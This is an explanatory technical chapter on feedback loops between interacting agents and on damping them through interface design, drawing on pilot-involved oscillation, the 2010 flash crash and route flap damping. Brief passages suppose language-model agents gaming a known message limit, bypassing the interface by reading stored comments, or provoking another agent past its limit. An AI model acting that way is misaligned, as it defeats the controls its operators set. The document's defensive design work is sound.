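The inputs in the first test must be steady. If the engineer replays the inputs recorded during the incident, an agent that merely follows its partner will reproduce the swings and appear to cause them. Recorded inputs belong in the second test, which checks only whether the agent did what its designers promised under those conditions.

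For the third test, the replacement should match the old agent's gain at the speed the loop varies. It should also come from a different model family, because two agents built on the same model may share a habit that their measured gain doesn't capture.

Cutting a connection completely is the least informative version of the fourth test, because it ends any feedback instability, whatever the cause. Weakening the connection in steps gives better evidence. If the interface in the forecasting example passed on only 90 per cent of each change in the forecast, the gain would be 1.08, and at 80 per cent it would be 0.96, so the instability should stop somewhere between 90 and 80 per cent. If it stopped only at 40 per cent, the engineer's model of the loop would be incomplete.

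Language models make the fourth test harder to interpret. The harness helps determine an agent's policy, so a slower or more selective interface may also change how the agent behaves. Repeating the second test with the new interface would reveal some of these changes. The engineer also has to compare the results with the stochastic floor.

### Pilots and their aircraft

An aircraft sometimes pitches or rolls back and forth while the pilot tries to steady it. Engineers called this a pilot-induced oscillation, or PIO, a name that blamed the pilot and that they have since had to rethink. A US military standard, quoted in the Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings*, defines a PIO as an oscillation "resulting from the efforts of the pilot to control the aircraft".

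The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) replaced the term "pilot-induced oscillation" (PIO) with "aircraft-pilot coupling". The study committee wanted to avoid presuming that the pilot was to blame, because it had concluded that most severe events result from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, especially in the flight control system. It also wanted a term that covered events in which the aircraft departs from its intended path without oscillating. For the oscillations, it kept the initials PIO but changed their meaning to "pilot-involved oscillation".

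The committee treated these events as instabilities of a closed loop, because the pilot reacts to the aircraft's motion and the aircraft reacts to the pilot. Investigators had often listed pilot error as the cause, since an aircraft left to its control system normally remains stable and the trouble begins only when a pilot tries to control it closely.

A January 1960 flight of the T-38 trainer shows how little we can learn from removing one part of a loop. A small, rapid oscillation began between the aircraft and its stability augmentation system, an automatic steadying device. The recording shows no force on the control stick at that point. The pilot switched off the device's pitch control to stop the oscillation and tried to steady the aircraft himself. An oscillation of 1.2 cycles per second then developed, reached 5 g in each direction within a cycle or so, and grew to 8 g, close to the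 aircraft's design limits. It ended when the pilot stopped trying to control the aircraft, but this does not prove that he alone was at fault, because the oscillation had developed only after the device's pitch control was switched off.

The committee also warned that investigators can often work out in hindsight a sequence of actions that would have avoided the event, but a pilot usually couldn't have identified and carried it out in time. In most of the severe PIOs with flight recordings, the control surfaces had reached their maximum speed. A surface at that limit falls further behind the pilot's commands as the commands get larger, so the delay grows just when it does the most harm. With electronic controls, the stick may give the pilot no sign of this.

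Even with the new term, the National Research Council accepts that some events are properly pilot error, because the pilot was controlling the aircraft in a way that didn't suit the task. It also excludes forced oscillations, which a pilot produces by deliberately moving the stick back and forth. But airline pilots with no training in the subject often blamed a PIO on their own lack of skill, and the committee thought this presumption of blame had probably reduced the number of reports.

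### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index suddenly dropped by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and reported their results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves expressed no view on the report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

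Markets were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had once made a similar sale using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This sale took about 20 minutes.

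High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, probably bought the first batch. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's volume. The sell program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

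The high-frequency traders had too few other buyers, so they began to pass contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. Unfilled buy orders shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade could go through. An auction then set the opening price. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

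A separate crisis then followed in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had halted automatically after the sharp fall, so that staff could check for errors and assess the risk. Some firms then offered to trade less and others withdrew, which was prudent for each of them. But because many did so at once, some orders could be filled only at prices that no one had expected to use. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

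#### How strong was the volume loop?

The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes the link between selling and volume as positive feedback. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading soon afterwards, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program then sells 0.09m more. If nobody resells, m is 1 and the selling rule alone gives the loop a gain of only 0.09. The loop runs away only if m is above about 11.

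The staff's summary gives no estimate of m. The burst of trading before the pause shows that contracts could change hands very often without finding a lasting buyer, but the burst lasted only 14 seconds, and the program measured volume over a full minute. The volume loop may have been stable and only added to the selling. For example, if m was 8, the gain was 0.72, and an initial burst of selling would have grown to about 3.6 times its size. Falling prices also drove away buyers, creating a second positive loop that doesn't depend on the 9 per cent rule.

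#### Rival explanations

The staff treated the sell program as the trigger and blamed the collapse on its interaction with other traders' programs in a market that was already under stress. The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the company's response that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had risen during its sale. The E-mini rose only in the last few minutes of the sale, after the pause.

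Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. In a May 2014 version, they conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. These traders tend to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moves, which speeds up the move. This makes little difference in a calm market, but when most orders are on one side, it can push the price further in the same direction.

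The version that a journal accepted in 2016 emphasizes blame less. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the overall relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices while the market was falling, but the slower market makers' pattern did change. Together, the two groups never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 on sale, so the crash fits a theory in which intermediaries can absorb only limited risk. The study and the staff report are not independent evidence, because the staff based part of their account on the study's first draft.

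US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. His large sell orders gave a false impression of supply and pushed prices down so he could profit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) records that he activated one of his automated programs about 14 times on the day of the crash. While the program was active, its orders made up on average over 20 per cent of the sell side of the order book.

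*‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reported that the trader had admitted charges of contributing to the crash. The account of the facts in his plea agreement contains no such admission. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and the spoofing count concerned a day in March 2014. When he was sentenced to a year's home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

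#### The tests applied to the crash

Nobody can rerun that afternoon, so we can only use the tests to organise the evidence. Under the first test, the crash was partly forced, because the fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts whatever anyone else did, and Sarao was adding false orders for his own reasons. But neither explains the crash without the state of the market. Sarao had used the same program on each of the two previous days, and about 3,650 times over several years. Waddell & Reed's argument about normal conditions also gives this view some support.

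On the second test, the sell program appears to have followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders' programs behaved much as they had on calmer days. The sell program passes only because its specification set no limit on price or on the speed of the sale. Sarao's orders fail the test under any lawful specification.

There is no good evidence for the third test. The company's earlier sale was slower and avoided a crash, but it used a different policy on a different day, so it can't show what another program of similar responsiveness would have done on 6 May.

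The five-second pause comes closest to the fourth test. The sell program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in about six minutes after it. Its rule hadn't changed and it was selling more than twice as fast, yet the price rose. This makes the earlier fall hard to explain by the program's selling alone, and suggests that the missing buyers mattered more and that the pause gave them time to return. But traders could also revise their policies during the pause, and without a second run nobody can know whether the price was about to turn anyway.

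The feedback loop explains the fastest part of the fall better than any single agent does, but how much each factor contributed is still open to dispute. The most clearly avoidable decision was the use of a selling rule that ignored price, since the same company had used more careful methods before.

### Objections to blaming the loop

An agent's gain is part of its policy. In the forecasting example, a is how strongly the ordering agent responds, so lowering a changes that agent's policy. The fourth test must therefore adjust something outside the agents, such as the share of each change that the interface passes on. If the only cure is to make an agent less responsive, we can say only that its gain is too high for this partner. A gain of 1.5 is safe with any partner whose gain is below two-thirds, so whether it counts as a defect depends on which partners the designers promised the agent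 could work with.

Ko and Geiping also found in their debate experiments that some models pull their partners more than others do. A team might reasonably avoid a model that destabilizes most of the groups it joins, and the third test can support that decision. If the instability follows one model from group to group, and other models with a similar measured gain don't cause it, then something about that model explains it. If the other models do cause it, the gain is the explanation, and banning one model will not prevent further incidents.

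The objection about visible escalation is harder to answer, because a competent agent should notice when a price reaches millions of dollars or when the last fifty messages have all been thanks. An agent that carries on may be defective even if it follows its rule, depending on what it could observe and do at the time. The sell program of 2010 took no account of price, so it could not react to a collapse, and the fault lies with the choice of inputs. A language model that rereads the whole conversation before each reply has the repetition in its input. If its specification includes stopping when an exchange has become pointless, and it continues, it fails the second test and the engineer should repair it. The loop may still need attention, because quitting at an absurd price does not stabilize the smaller swings.

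A finding that the loop caused the instability should name whoever set each parameter and whoever connected the agents. Otherwise it can excuse those people, which would be convenient for every company involved. Someone chose the 9 per cent rule, and someone at the exchange chose the five-second pause. When the National Research Council stopped presuming that pilots were to blame, it similarly directed attention to the designers of flight control systems, who could change those systems. If two companies each chose a reasonable setting and neither could see the other's, the operator of the shared system may be the only party that could have prevented the instability.

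An investigation can find that the loop explains an instability and also that a participant is responsible for misconduct, because these are separate findings. Sarao was guilty of placing deceptive orders, and prosecutors did not need to prove that those orders had caused the crash.

### Reports that demand one agent and one step

Suppose an incident form has fields for the agent that caused the failure and the step at which it did so. A natural rule is to pick the earliest step that, if corrected, would have prevented the failure. In the forecasting example, an error of one box grows past 1,000 boxes after 38 round trips. Correcting any step along the way would have interrupted the growth, so every step qualifies, and both agents took some of them. The earliest is the forecast that was one box too high, which nobody would call a mistake. Correcting it would only have postponed the failure,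 because the next small error would have grown in the same way.

An incident form with a field for the faulty agent has no space for a cause that is the product of two agents' responses and is the same at every step. The investigator will probably name the agent with the largest deviation or the last one to act. The team will then replace that agent, perhaps with one of the same gain, and close the case.

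Identifying more roles in a failure helps somewhat. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for groups of language-model agents that tracks influence through messages, memory, tools and execution. When the monitor detects a spreading failure, it identifies an origin, a strongest amplifier, a "bridge" that passes the influence on to others, and the main paths. But it was designed for attacks, and *CASPIAN* defines the origin as the place where abnormal influence enters the system. A loop can be unstable without abnormal influence, so the origin may just be ordinary random variation. The monitor also infers influence from how well one agent's activity predicts another's, without changing a gain or replacing an agent to see what happens.

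A useful report on the shop would give the loop gain as 1.2 and note that cutting either agent's response by more than a sixth would stabilize the loop. It would also record that the purchasing team set the reserve, and that whoever connected the two agents let the shop's own orders feed into the forecast as evidence of demand.

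## Designing damping into the interfaces between agents

The loop between the shop's forecasting and ordering agents would settle if either agent responded less strongly. But an engineer who connects two agents often can't change how they respond, because another company supplies them or because they use language models that nobody can adjust that precisely. The interface is usually easier to change. It can weaken a message, make an agent wait for up-to-date information, limit how often an agent acts, or block a reply. Which of these helps depends on why the loop is unstable.

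### Weaker responses

Suppose an agent's full response would multiply a deviation x by g, but the interface lets the quantity move only a fraction α of the way to that response. A share of the old deviation, (1 − α)x, stays in place, and the response adds αgx. Together they give

x(t+1) = [1 + α(g − 1)]·x(t)

Engineers call this smoothing. If g is −1.5, the multiplier is 1 − 2.5α, which lies between −1 and 1 for any α between 0 and 0.8. At α = 0.4, the deviation disappears in one step. If g is 1.2, the multiplier is 1 + 0.2α, which is above 1 for any positive α. At α = 0.5, the deviation still doubles, but in about seven steps instead of four. This is why slower updating worked for the three navigation services, whose errors alternated in sign, but not for the two house-valuation companies, whose errors kept growing in the same direction.

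To lower g in a runaway loop, the shop's interface could pass on only 80 per cent of each change in the forecast. The ordering agent would never receive the other 20 per cent, whereas smoothing would deliver it in later steps.

Anchoring an agent's output to a fixed outside reference also lowers the gain. Suppose bordeebook's program had given half the weight to its usual rule and half to a fixed reference price, such as the $35.54 of a used copy. The booksellers' loop gain would have fallen from 1.27 to 0.63, and bordeebook's price would have settled at about $49. With only a quarter of the weight on the reference, the gain would have been 0.95. The loop would still have been stable, but bordeebook's price would have settled at about $183, so a weak anchor can stop a runaway and still leave the result far from the reference. In a text loop, the interface could attach the original brief,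 unaltered, to every message. An engineer would have to measure how strongly this holds a particular model to the brief.

A cap is simpler, but it leaves the loop running at the limit, like the drafts that stayed at 4,000 words. It is safer to stop the exchange at the cap and alert someone.

Unlike smoothing an agent's actions, averaging its inputs makes it act on older information. With no other delay, an agent that acts on only the latest report is stable if its correction strength is below 2. That limit falls to 1.5 if the agent averages the last three reports, 0.95 with five, and 0.49 with ten. Averaging still helps against random noise, but the engineer has to weaken the correction as the average includes more reports.

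### Waiting for the last change to show

An agent with a delay of five steps can't safely use a correction strength β of 0.5 at every step, since the ceiling is 0.285. If the interface accepts only one change every six steps, the agent responds to an excess of 100 by removing 50. Before the next change, it has read the new excess of 50, so it removes 25. Each correction takes account of the last one and multiplies the error by 1 − β, as if there were no delay.

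The minimum dwell time that achieves this is δ + 1 steps. The table compares four ways of correcting an excess of 100 when the first correction takes effect at step 6.

| Strength and frequency | Step 6 | Step 12 | Step 18 | Step 24 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, every step | 50 | −225 | 138 | 381 | −778 |
| 0.067, every step | 93 | 54 | 25 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.5, every sixth step | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
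| 0.9, every sixth step | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the largest strength that avoids overshoot when the agent acts at every step. Correcting weakly at every step reduces the excess more slowly at first than correcting every sixth step at a strength of 0.5, but both take about equally long to bring it below 1. A dwell time also makes much stronger corrections safe.

A dwell time makes correction slower. Without the delay, a strength of 0.5 would halve the error at every step instead of every sixth. If a new disturbance arrives just too late for the agent's next reading, the first correction takes effect 11 steps after the disturbance, whereas an agent that acts at every step always needs 6. If the loop runs away because of positive feedback, a dwell time slows the runaway but doesn't stop it.

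A dwell time that is one step too short loses much of its benefit. If the agent in the example acts every fifth step, each reading misses the effect of the latest correction, and the ceiling on strength drops from 2 to 1. Delays also change, and *Taming the Agentic RAN* notes that a different way of delivering the AURA arbiter's commands to the base station would need a new measurement.

Version numbers avoid the need to guess how long an agent should wait. The interface numbers every state and accepts a change only if the agent based it on a version that includes the last accepted change. The wait then grows automatically with the delay. However, if the interface requires the latest version and a third agent edits constantly, every correction will arrive out of date and the wait can become endless.

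The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents call tools, has a convenient place for a version number. MCP removed sessions in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool that needs to remember something between calls now issues an explicit handle, which the model passes back with its next call. The project reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle. An editing tool could issue a new handle for every version and refuse changes that come with an old handle.

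Another way to deal with delay is to send the desired value instead of a change. An agent that receives "cut 50 words" twice may cut 100, but a request for a 200-word summary can arrive late or twice without causing this problem. More generally, when an agent's next state depends only on the delayed message and not on its current state, correction strength in Itkin's model has a ceiling of 1, whatever the delay. However, the agent overwrites any changes that occurred while the message was in transit.

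### Acting less often

A deadband stops agents from correcting small deviations. Suppose a loop has a gain of −1.5, and neither agent responds to deviations of less than 10. A deviation of 8 gets no response, while a deviation of 12 becomes −18 and then 27. The deadband prevents corrections near the fixed point but doesn't make the loop stable for larger deviations. It also has to be wider than the ordinary random variation, or the agents will correct sampling noise.

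The reference point for measuring changes matters too. If an approving agent ignores any change of less than 5 per cent from the previous version, a document can grow by 4 per cent a version and more than double in 20 versions without the agent objecting. An engineer can prevent this by measuring each version's deviation from a fixed specification.

A rate limit restricts the number of messages in a given time. It protects the service behind it, but may destabilise a loop by adding delay. If agents send 12 messages a minute through an interface that delivers 10, then after an hour 120 messages are waiting and a new one takes 12 minutes to arrive. In the worst pilot-involved oscillations, the aircraft's control surfaces caused the same kind of growing delay. An interface that keeps only the newest message on each subject avoids the queue. Rate limits also don't prevent slow loops, such as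 the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux.

#### Backoff and jitter

Retries can create positive feedback. When an overloaded service fails, the agents calling it try again, which increases the load. If a request passes through a chain of three agents and each makes up to four attempts, the service at the end can receive 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts.

With exponential backoff, an agent doubles its wait after each failure. If it waits 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, it makes six attempts in the first minute, compared with about 60 if it retried every second. But its next wait is 32 seconds, so it may stay idle for up to that long after the service recovers.

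If two agents collide and wait the same amount of time before retrying, they will collide again. Adding random jitter to the wait makes another collision less likely. Suppose each agent picks at random from two time slots after the first collision, four after the second and eight after the third. The chance that they collide on all three retries is ½ × ¼ × ⅛, or 1 in 64.

Jitter also breaks cycles that depend on simultaneous moves, such as the two-round cycle of the competing companies. The random differences in timing must be longer than the delay, or each agent will still act before it can see what the other did. Jitter does not remove positive feedback, so in the model of the 5G network, the quota and the cap would stop swinging but still run to opposite limits.

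#### Sharing a limited resource

Computers on the early internet responded to lost data by sending it again, which added to the congestion that had caused the loss. From 1986 the network collapsed several times, and very little useful data got through. The remedy, still used in many versions, is additive increase and multiplicative decrease, in which each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount while data gets through and halves it when data goes missing.

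Suppose two agents share a service that can handle 100 calls a minute. One makes 80 and the other 20. When they exceed the limit, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Each then raises its rate in steps of one call a minute until the total is back at the limit, with the agents at 65 and 35. The next cut and recovery bring them to 57.5 and 42.5. The increases leave the difference between the agents unchanged and each cut halves it, so their rates converge without the agents exchanging messages. If both had cut their rates by the same number of calls, the first would have kept its advantage.

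The total keeps swinging between about 50 and 100 calls a minute, a limit cycle that the designers accepted, and on average a quarter of the capacity goes unused. The method also depends on every agent following it, because an agent that doesn't slow down will take whatever capacity the others give up. It is therefore better for the interface to enforce the cuts if the agents come from different companies.

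### Ending the exchange

Automatic email replies have produced loops for decades. One person's out-of-office program answers a message, the answer triggers another person's out-of-office program, and the two keep replying to each other. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out an internet standard to prevent this. An automatic reply carries a header field, Auto-Submitted, with the value "auto-replied", and a program should not answer any message whose Auto-Submitted field has a value other than "no".

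If both programs follow the rule, the loop ends after the first automatic reply. If only one does, the loop may continue. Suppose Anna's program follows the rule, while Ben's answers everything and marks nothing. The replies from Ben's program look as if a person wrote them, so Anna's program answers them. Another rule in the standard stops this loop, even if only Anna's program follows it. A program should not send the same absence notice to the same person more than once in several days, and the recommended default is seven days.

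Moore also recommends sending each automatic reply to only one address. This guards against "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several others, each of which triggers several more. The standard can limit deliberate attacks but not prevent them, because email addresses are easy to forge.

Language-model agents can't ignore all automatic messages, because their job may be to answer other agents. A marker that means "no reply needed" would be more useful for them. If the harness did not call the model after a message with this marker, the all-night conversation between Claudius and Seymour Cash could have ended at the first farewell. An agent might never use the marker, though, so the interface also needs its own limit.

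#### Hop counts and budgets

Every packet on the internet carries a number that each router reduces by one. The router that reduces it to zero discards the packet, so a packet caught in a loop eventually disappears. Messages between agents could carry a hop count that works the same way, with each reply's count one lower than that of the message it answers.

A hop count limits the length of a chain but not the number of branches. If each message draws 1.2 replies on average, a limit of 10 hops allows about 32 messages in total, and a limit of 30 allows about 1,400. If four agents answer every message, a limit of 10 hops allows about 1.4 million. A shared budget is safer in a group. For example, the first message might carry a budget of 100 messages, and each sender would divide its remaining share among the replies it requests. The total then can't exceed 100, however much the conversation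 branches.

The harness should do this counting, because a language model may forget or miscount. Even then, an agent can escape the limit by starting a new conversation. For instance, each run of the recurring job that Flux scheduled during the nine-day conversation would start with a count of zero unless the harness linked it to the earlier count.

#### Limits in current frameworks and protocols

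Toolkits for building agents usually limit the number of steps in a run. LangGraph has a recursion limit, for instance, and OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns. These limits stop an agent that keeps calling tools within one run, but they may not stop two separately operated agents from answering each other indefinitely. If every incoming message starts a new run, each run can finish after two or three steps, so neither agent reaches its limit.

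A limit on the whole exchange has to travel with the messages. The main open standard for messages between agents from different suppliers is Agent2Agent (A2A), and Microsoft (2026) describes version 1.0 as its first stable, production-ready version. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documents messages in this style. It lists fields for the message's identity, context, task, sender role, content, metadata and extensions, but none for hops or remaining turns. The corresponding list for another Google Cloud product has no such field either.

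Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires the metadata in every MCP request to contain the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and Model Context Protocol's *Class MetaKeys* adds a key that identifies the client. None of these fields counts hops, and neither protocol appears to define a standard hop count. Developers can add their own hop count to the metadata, but it works only if every agent in the loop copies and lowers it.

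The closest thing to a loop marker in these fields is metadata for tracing, which lets engineers match up log entries from different systems. The Model Context Protocol project documents three keys for this, one of which can hold an identifier that stays the same throughout a chain of requests. An interface could count the requests with the same identifier and stop delivering them after the hundredth, but it would miss a loop in which any agent drops the identifier or creates a new one.

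### When damping makes recovery slower

Network operators have also tried a more selective limit on the internet, with mixed results. Networks announce their routes to each other through a protocol called BGP. In the 1990s, some routes appeared and disappeared so often that the updates overloaded routers. When a router failed under this load, it created more updates for the others, which could then fail too. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998) report in *BGP Route Flap Damping* that such sustained oscillations had already happened.

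A fixed waiting time would have needed to be tens of minutes or even hours long to stop the unstable routes, and it would have delayed the stable ones too. Villamizar and colleagues therefore describe a penalty based on each route's history. Each time a route changes, the router increases that route's penalty, which then decays exponentially. The router stops using the route when the penalty exceeds an upper threshold and resumes when the penalty falls below a lower one. By default on Cisco's routers, a withdrawal added 1,000 points, the penalty halved every 15 minutes, and the thresholds were 2,000 and 750. Three withdrawals two minutes apart put a route out of use for about 28 minutes.

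*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) found that a single withdrawal could trigger the same punishment. In its example, five networks are all connected to each other, and a sixth, X, is connected only to network 5. Network 1 withdraws its route to some destination. The other four try the routes they last heard from each other, but these all run through network 1 too, so they no longer work. Meanwhile, network 5 sends X three changed routes and then a withdrawal. At 500 points for each change and 1,000 for the withdrawal, the penalty comes to nearly 2,500. When network 1 restores its route, X ignores it for at least 15 minutes, even though X has no other way to reach the destination.

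The damping mechanism had counted the network's own reaction to one event as four events. Mao and colleagues confirmed the problem on real Cisco and Juniper routers in a group of four networks, and calculated that the settings then recommended to operators could suppress a route for up to an hour. Their proposed fix, which ignores the steadily worsening routes typical of a search for alternatives, removed the problem in every network they simulated.

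Many operators turned damping off. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) recommended turning it back on with a much higher threshold. In a week of measurements from 2010, only 3 per cent of address blocks accounted for 36 per cent of the messages, so operators had little reason to suppress more than a few blocks.

| Upper threshold | Address blocks suppressed | Update traffic, compared with no damping |
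|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 53% |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 81% |
| 12,000 | 0.22% | 89% |

With a suppression threshold of 6,000, damping still removed a fifth of the traffic while suppressing only a tenth as many address blocks as before. Pelsser and colleagues recommend a threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They also suggest a test mode in which the router calculates the penalties but suppresses nothing, so an operator can see the effect of a setting before anyone loses a connection.

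A limiter between software agents could have the same problem. If one new date in a shared plan causes five agents to send updates, a limiter that locks the plan after four changes in a minute will lock it because of a single event. Counting updates with the same trace identifier as one event would avoid this. Pelsser and colleagues also mention that an attacker can create false changes to get someone else's route suppressed. A hostile agent could similarly provoke another agent into exceeding its limit.

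### Halts that agents can see coming

A trading halt temporarily breaks a market's feedback loop, as the five-second pause did in May 2010. Regulators have worried that a halt may speed up the fall if traders can see it coming. If a 7 per cent loss closes the market for the day, anyone who needs to sell has a reason to do so at 6 per cent. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it means the loop gain rises just before the halt begins.

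China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. A 5 per cent change in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent change ended it for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second within minutes of the market's reopening. The regulator suspended the scheme after four days of trading and acknowledged a magnet effect.

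In the United States, stock trading halts when the market has fallen 7 per cent, and again at 13 per cent. The market reached the first limit on four days in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but never reached the second. An industry working group that reviewed these halts concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm.

The wider gap between the American limits may have helped, since prices were still far from the second limit when traders returned after the first halt. But the two markets differed in many other ways, other factors were pushing both down, and nobody can observe what either would have done without halts. The Chinese case is good evidence that a halt can fail to stop a fall, but weaker evidence that the halts caused the fall.

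A language-model agent that knows its message limit might behave like those sellers. If it is told that a negotiation ends after 20 messages, it could save all its demands for the last message, when the other side can't respond. Hiding the limit would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't plan to finish well. A gradual limit, such as a wait that gets longer with each message, gives the agent less reason to rush at any particular point.

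### A worked design for two agents that revise a document

Suppose an engineer can change only the interface between two agents from different suppliers. One agent drafts a tender document and produces a new version every ten minutes, and the other sends back requested changes in length and comments on the content. The versions have begun to alternate between much too long and much too short, and the number of comments keeps growing.

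The engineer first measures the loop by running pairs of copies and adding 200 words to one copy in each pair. The first correction usually appears four versions later, so the delay δ is 3, though it is 5 in the slowest tests. The editing agent removes 130 of the 200 words on average, which gives a correction strength of 0.65. With 32 pairs and a random variation of 40 words in each copy's length, the margin of error is about ±0.1. At a delay of 3, the loop is stable only if the correction strength is below 0.445, so it is unstable even at the low end of the measured range, 0.55.

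The comment loop, by contrast, is self-reinforcing. Ten extra comments lead to about nine more, because the drafting agent responds by adding explanations that attract new comments. The gain is 0.9 ± 0.15, so it may be above one.

| Measurement | Setting in the interface |
|---|---|
| Delay of 3 versions, sometimes 5 | Accept a change in length only if the editing agent has seen the last one take effect |
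| Random variation of 40 words | Ignore lengths within 80 words of the specified length |
| Comment gain between 0.75 and 1.05 | Deliver only the seven most serious of every ten comments |
| Normal test runs end within 12 exchanges | Stop after 20 exchanges and send the last approved version to a person |

With the version check, the interface doesn't need to smooth length corrections. Each accepted correction multiplies the excess by 0.35, so one correction cuts an excess of 200 words to 70, which is inside the deadband. This takes 40 minutes at the usual delay and an hour at the longest. Smoothing alone would also work, but to stay stable at the longest delay, the interface could pass on no more than 38 per cent of each correction, and less if the engineer wanted a margin.

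Delivering seven comments in ten reduces the gain to 0.63, or to 0.74 at the top of the range. The interface can store the other three for a person to read, but it must not queue them for later delivery, because that would restore the original gain.

The engineer first runs these rules in a test mode that records what they would have blocked. If they would have blocked many useful changes in normal work, the settings are too strict. The engineer then switches the rules on and repeats the disturbance. One accepted correction should reduce an excess of 200 words to between 50 and 90 on average. Twenty extra comments should fall to about 13 on the next round trip and 8 on the one after.

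The last tests imitate faults. When the engineer delivers one correction twice, the interface should refuse the duplicate. Slowing the editing agent to a delay of ten versions should lengthen the process but not cause swings. Restarting the drafting agent in the middle of an exchange should not reset the count of exchanges.

If the number of comments still grows, a path between the agents may be bypassing the interface. For example, the drafting agent might have access to the folder where the interface stores undelivered comments. The engineer would then have to close that path or include it in the loop and measure the gain again. The engineer would also have to remeasure the gain after changing the model or harness on either side, because the settings depend on how the old one responded and the new one may respond differently.
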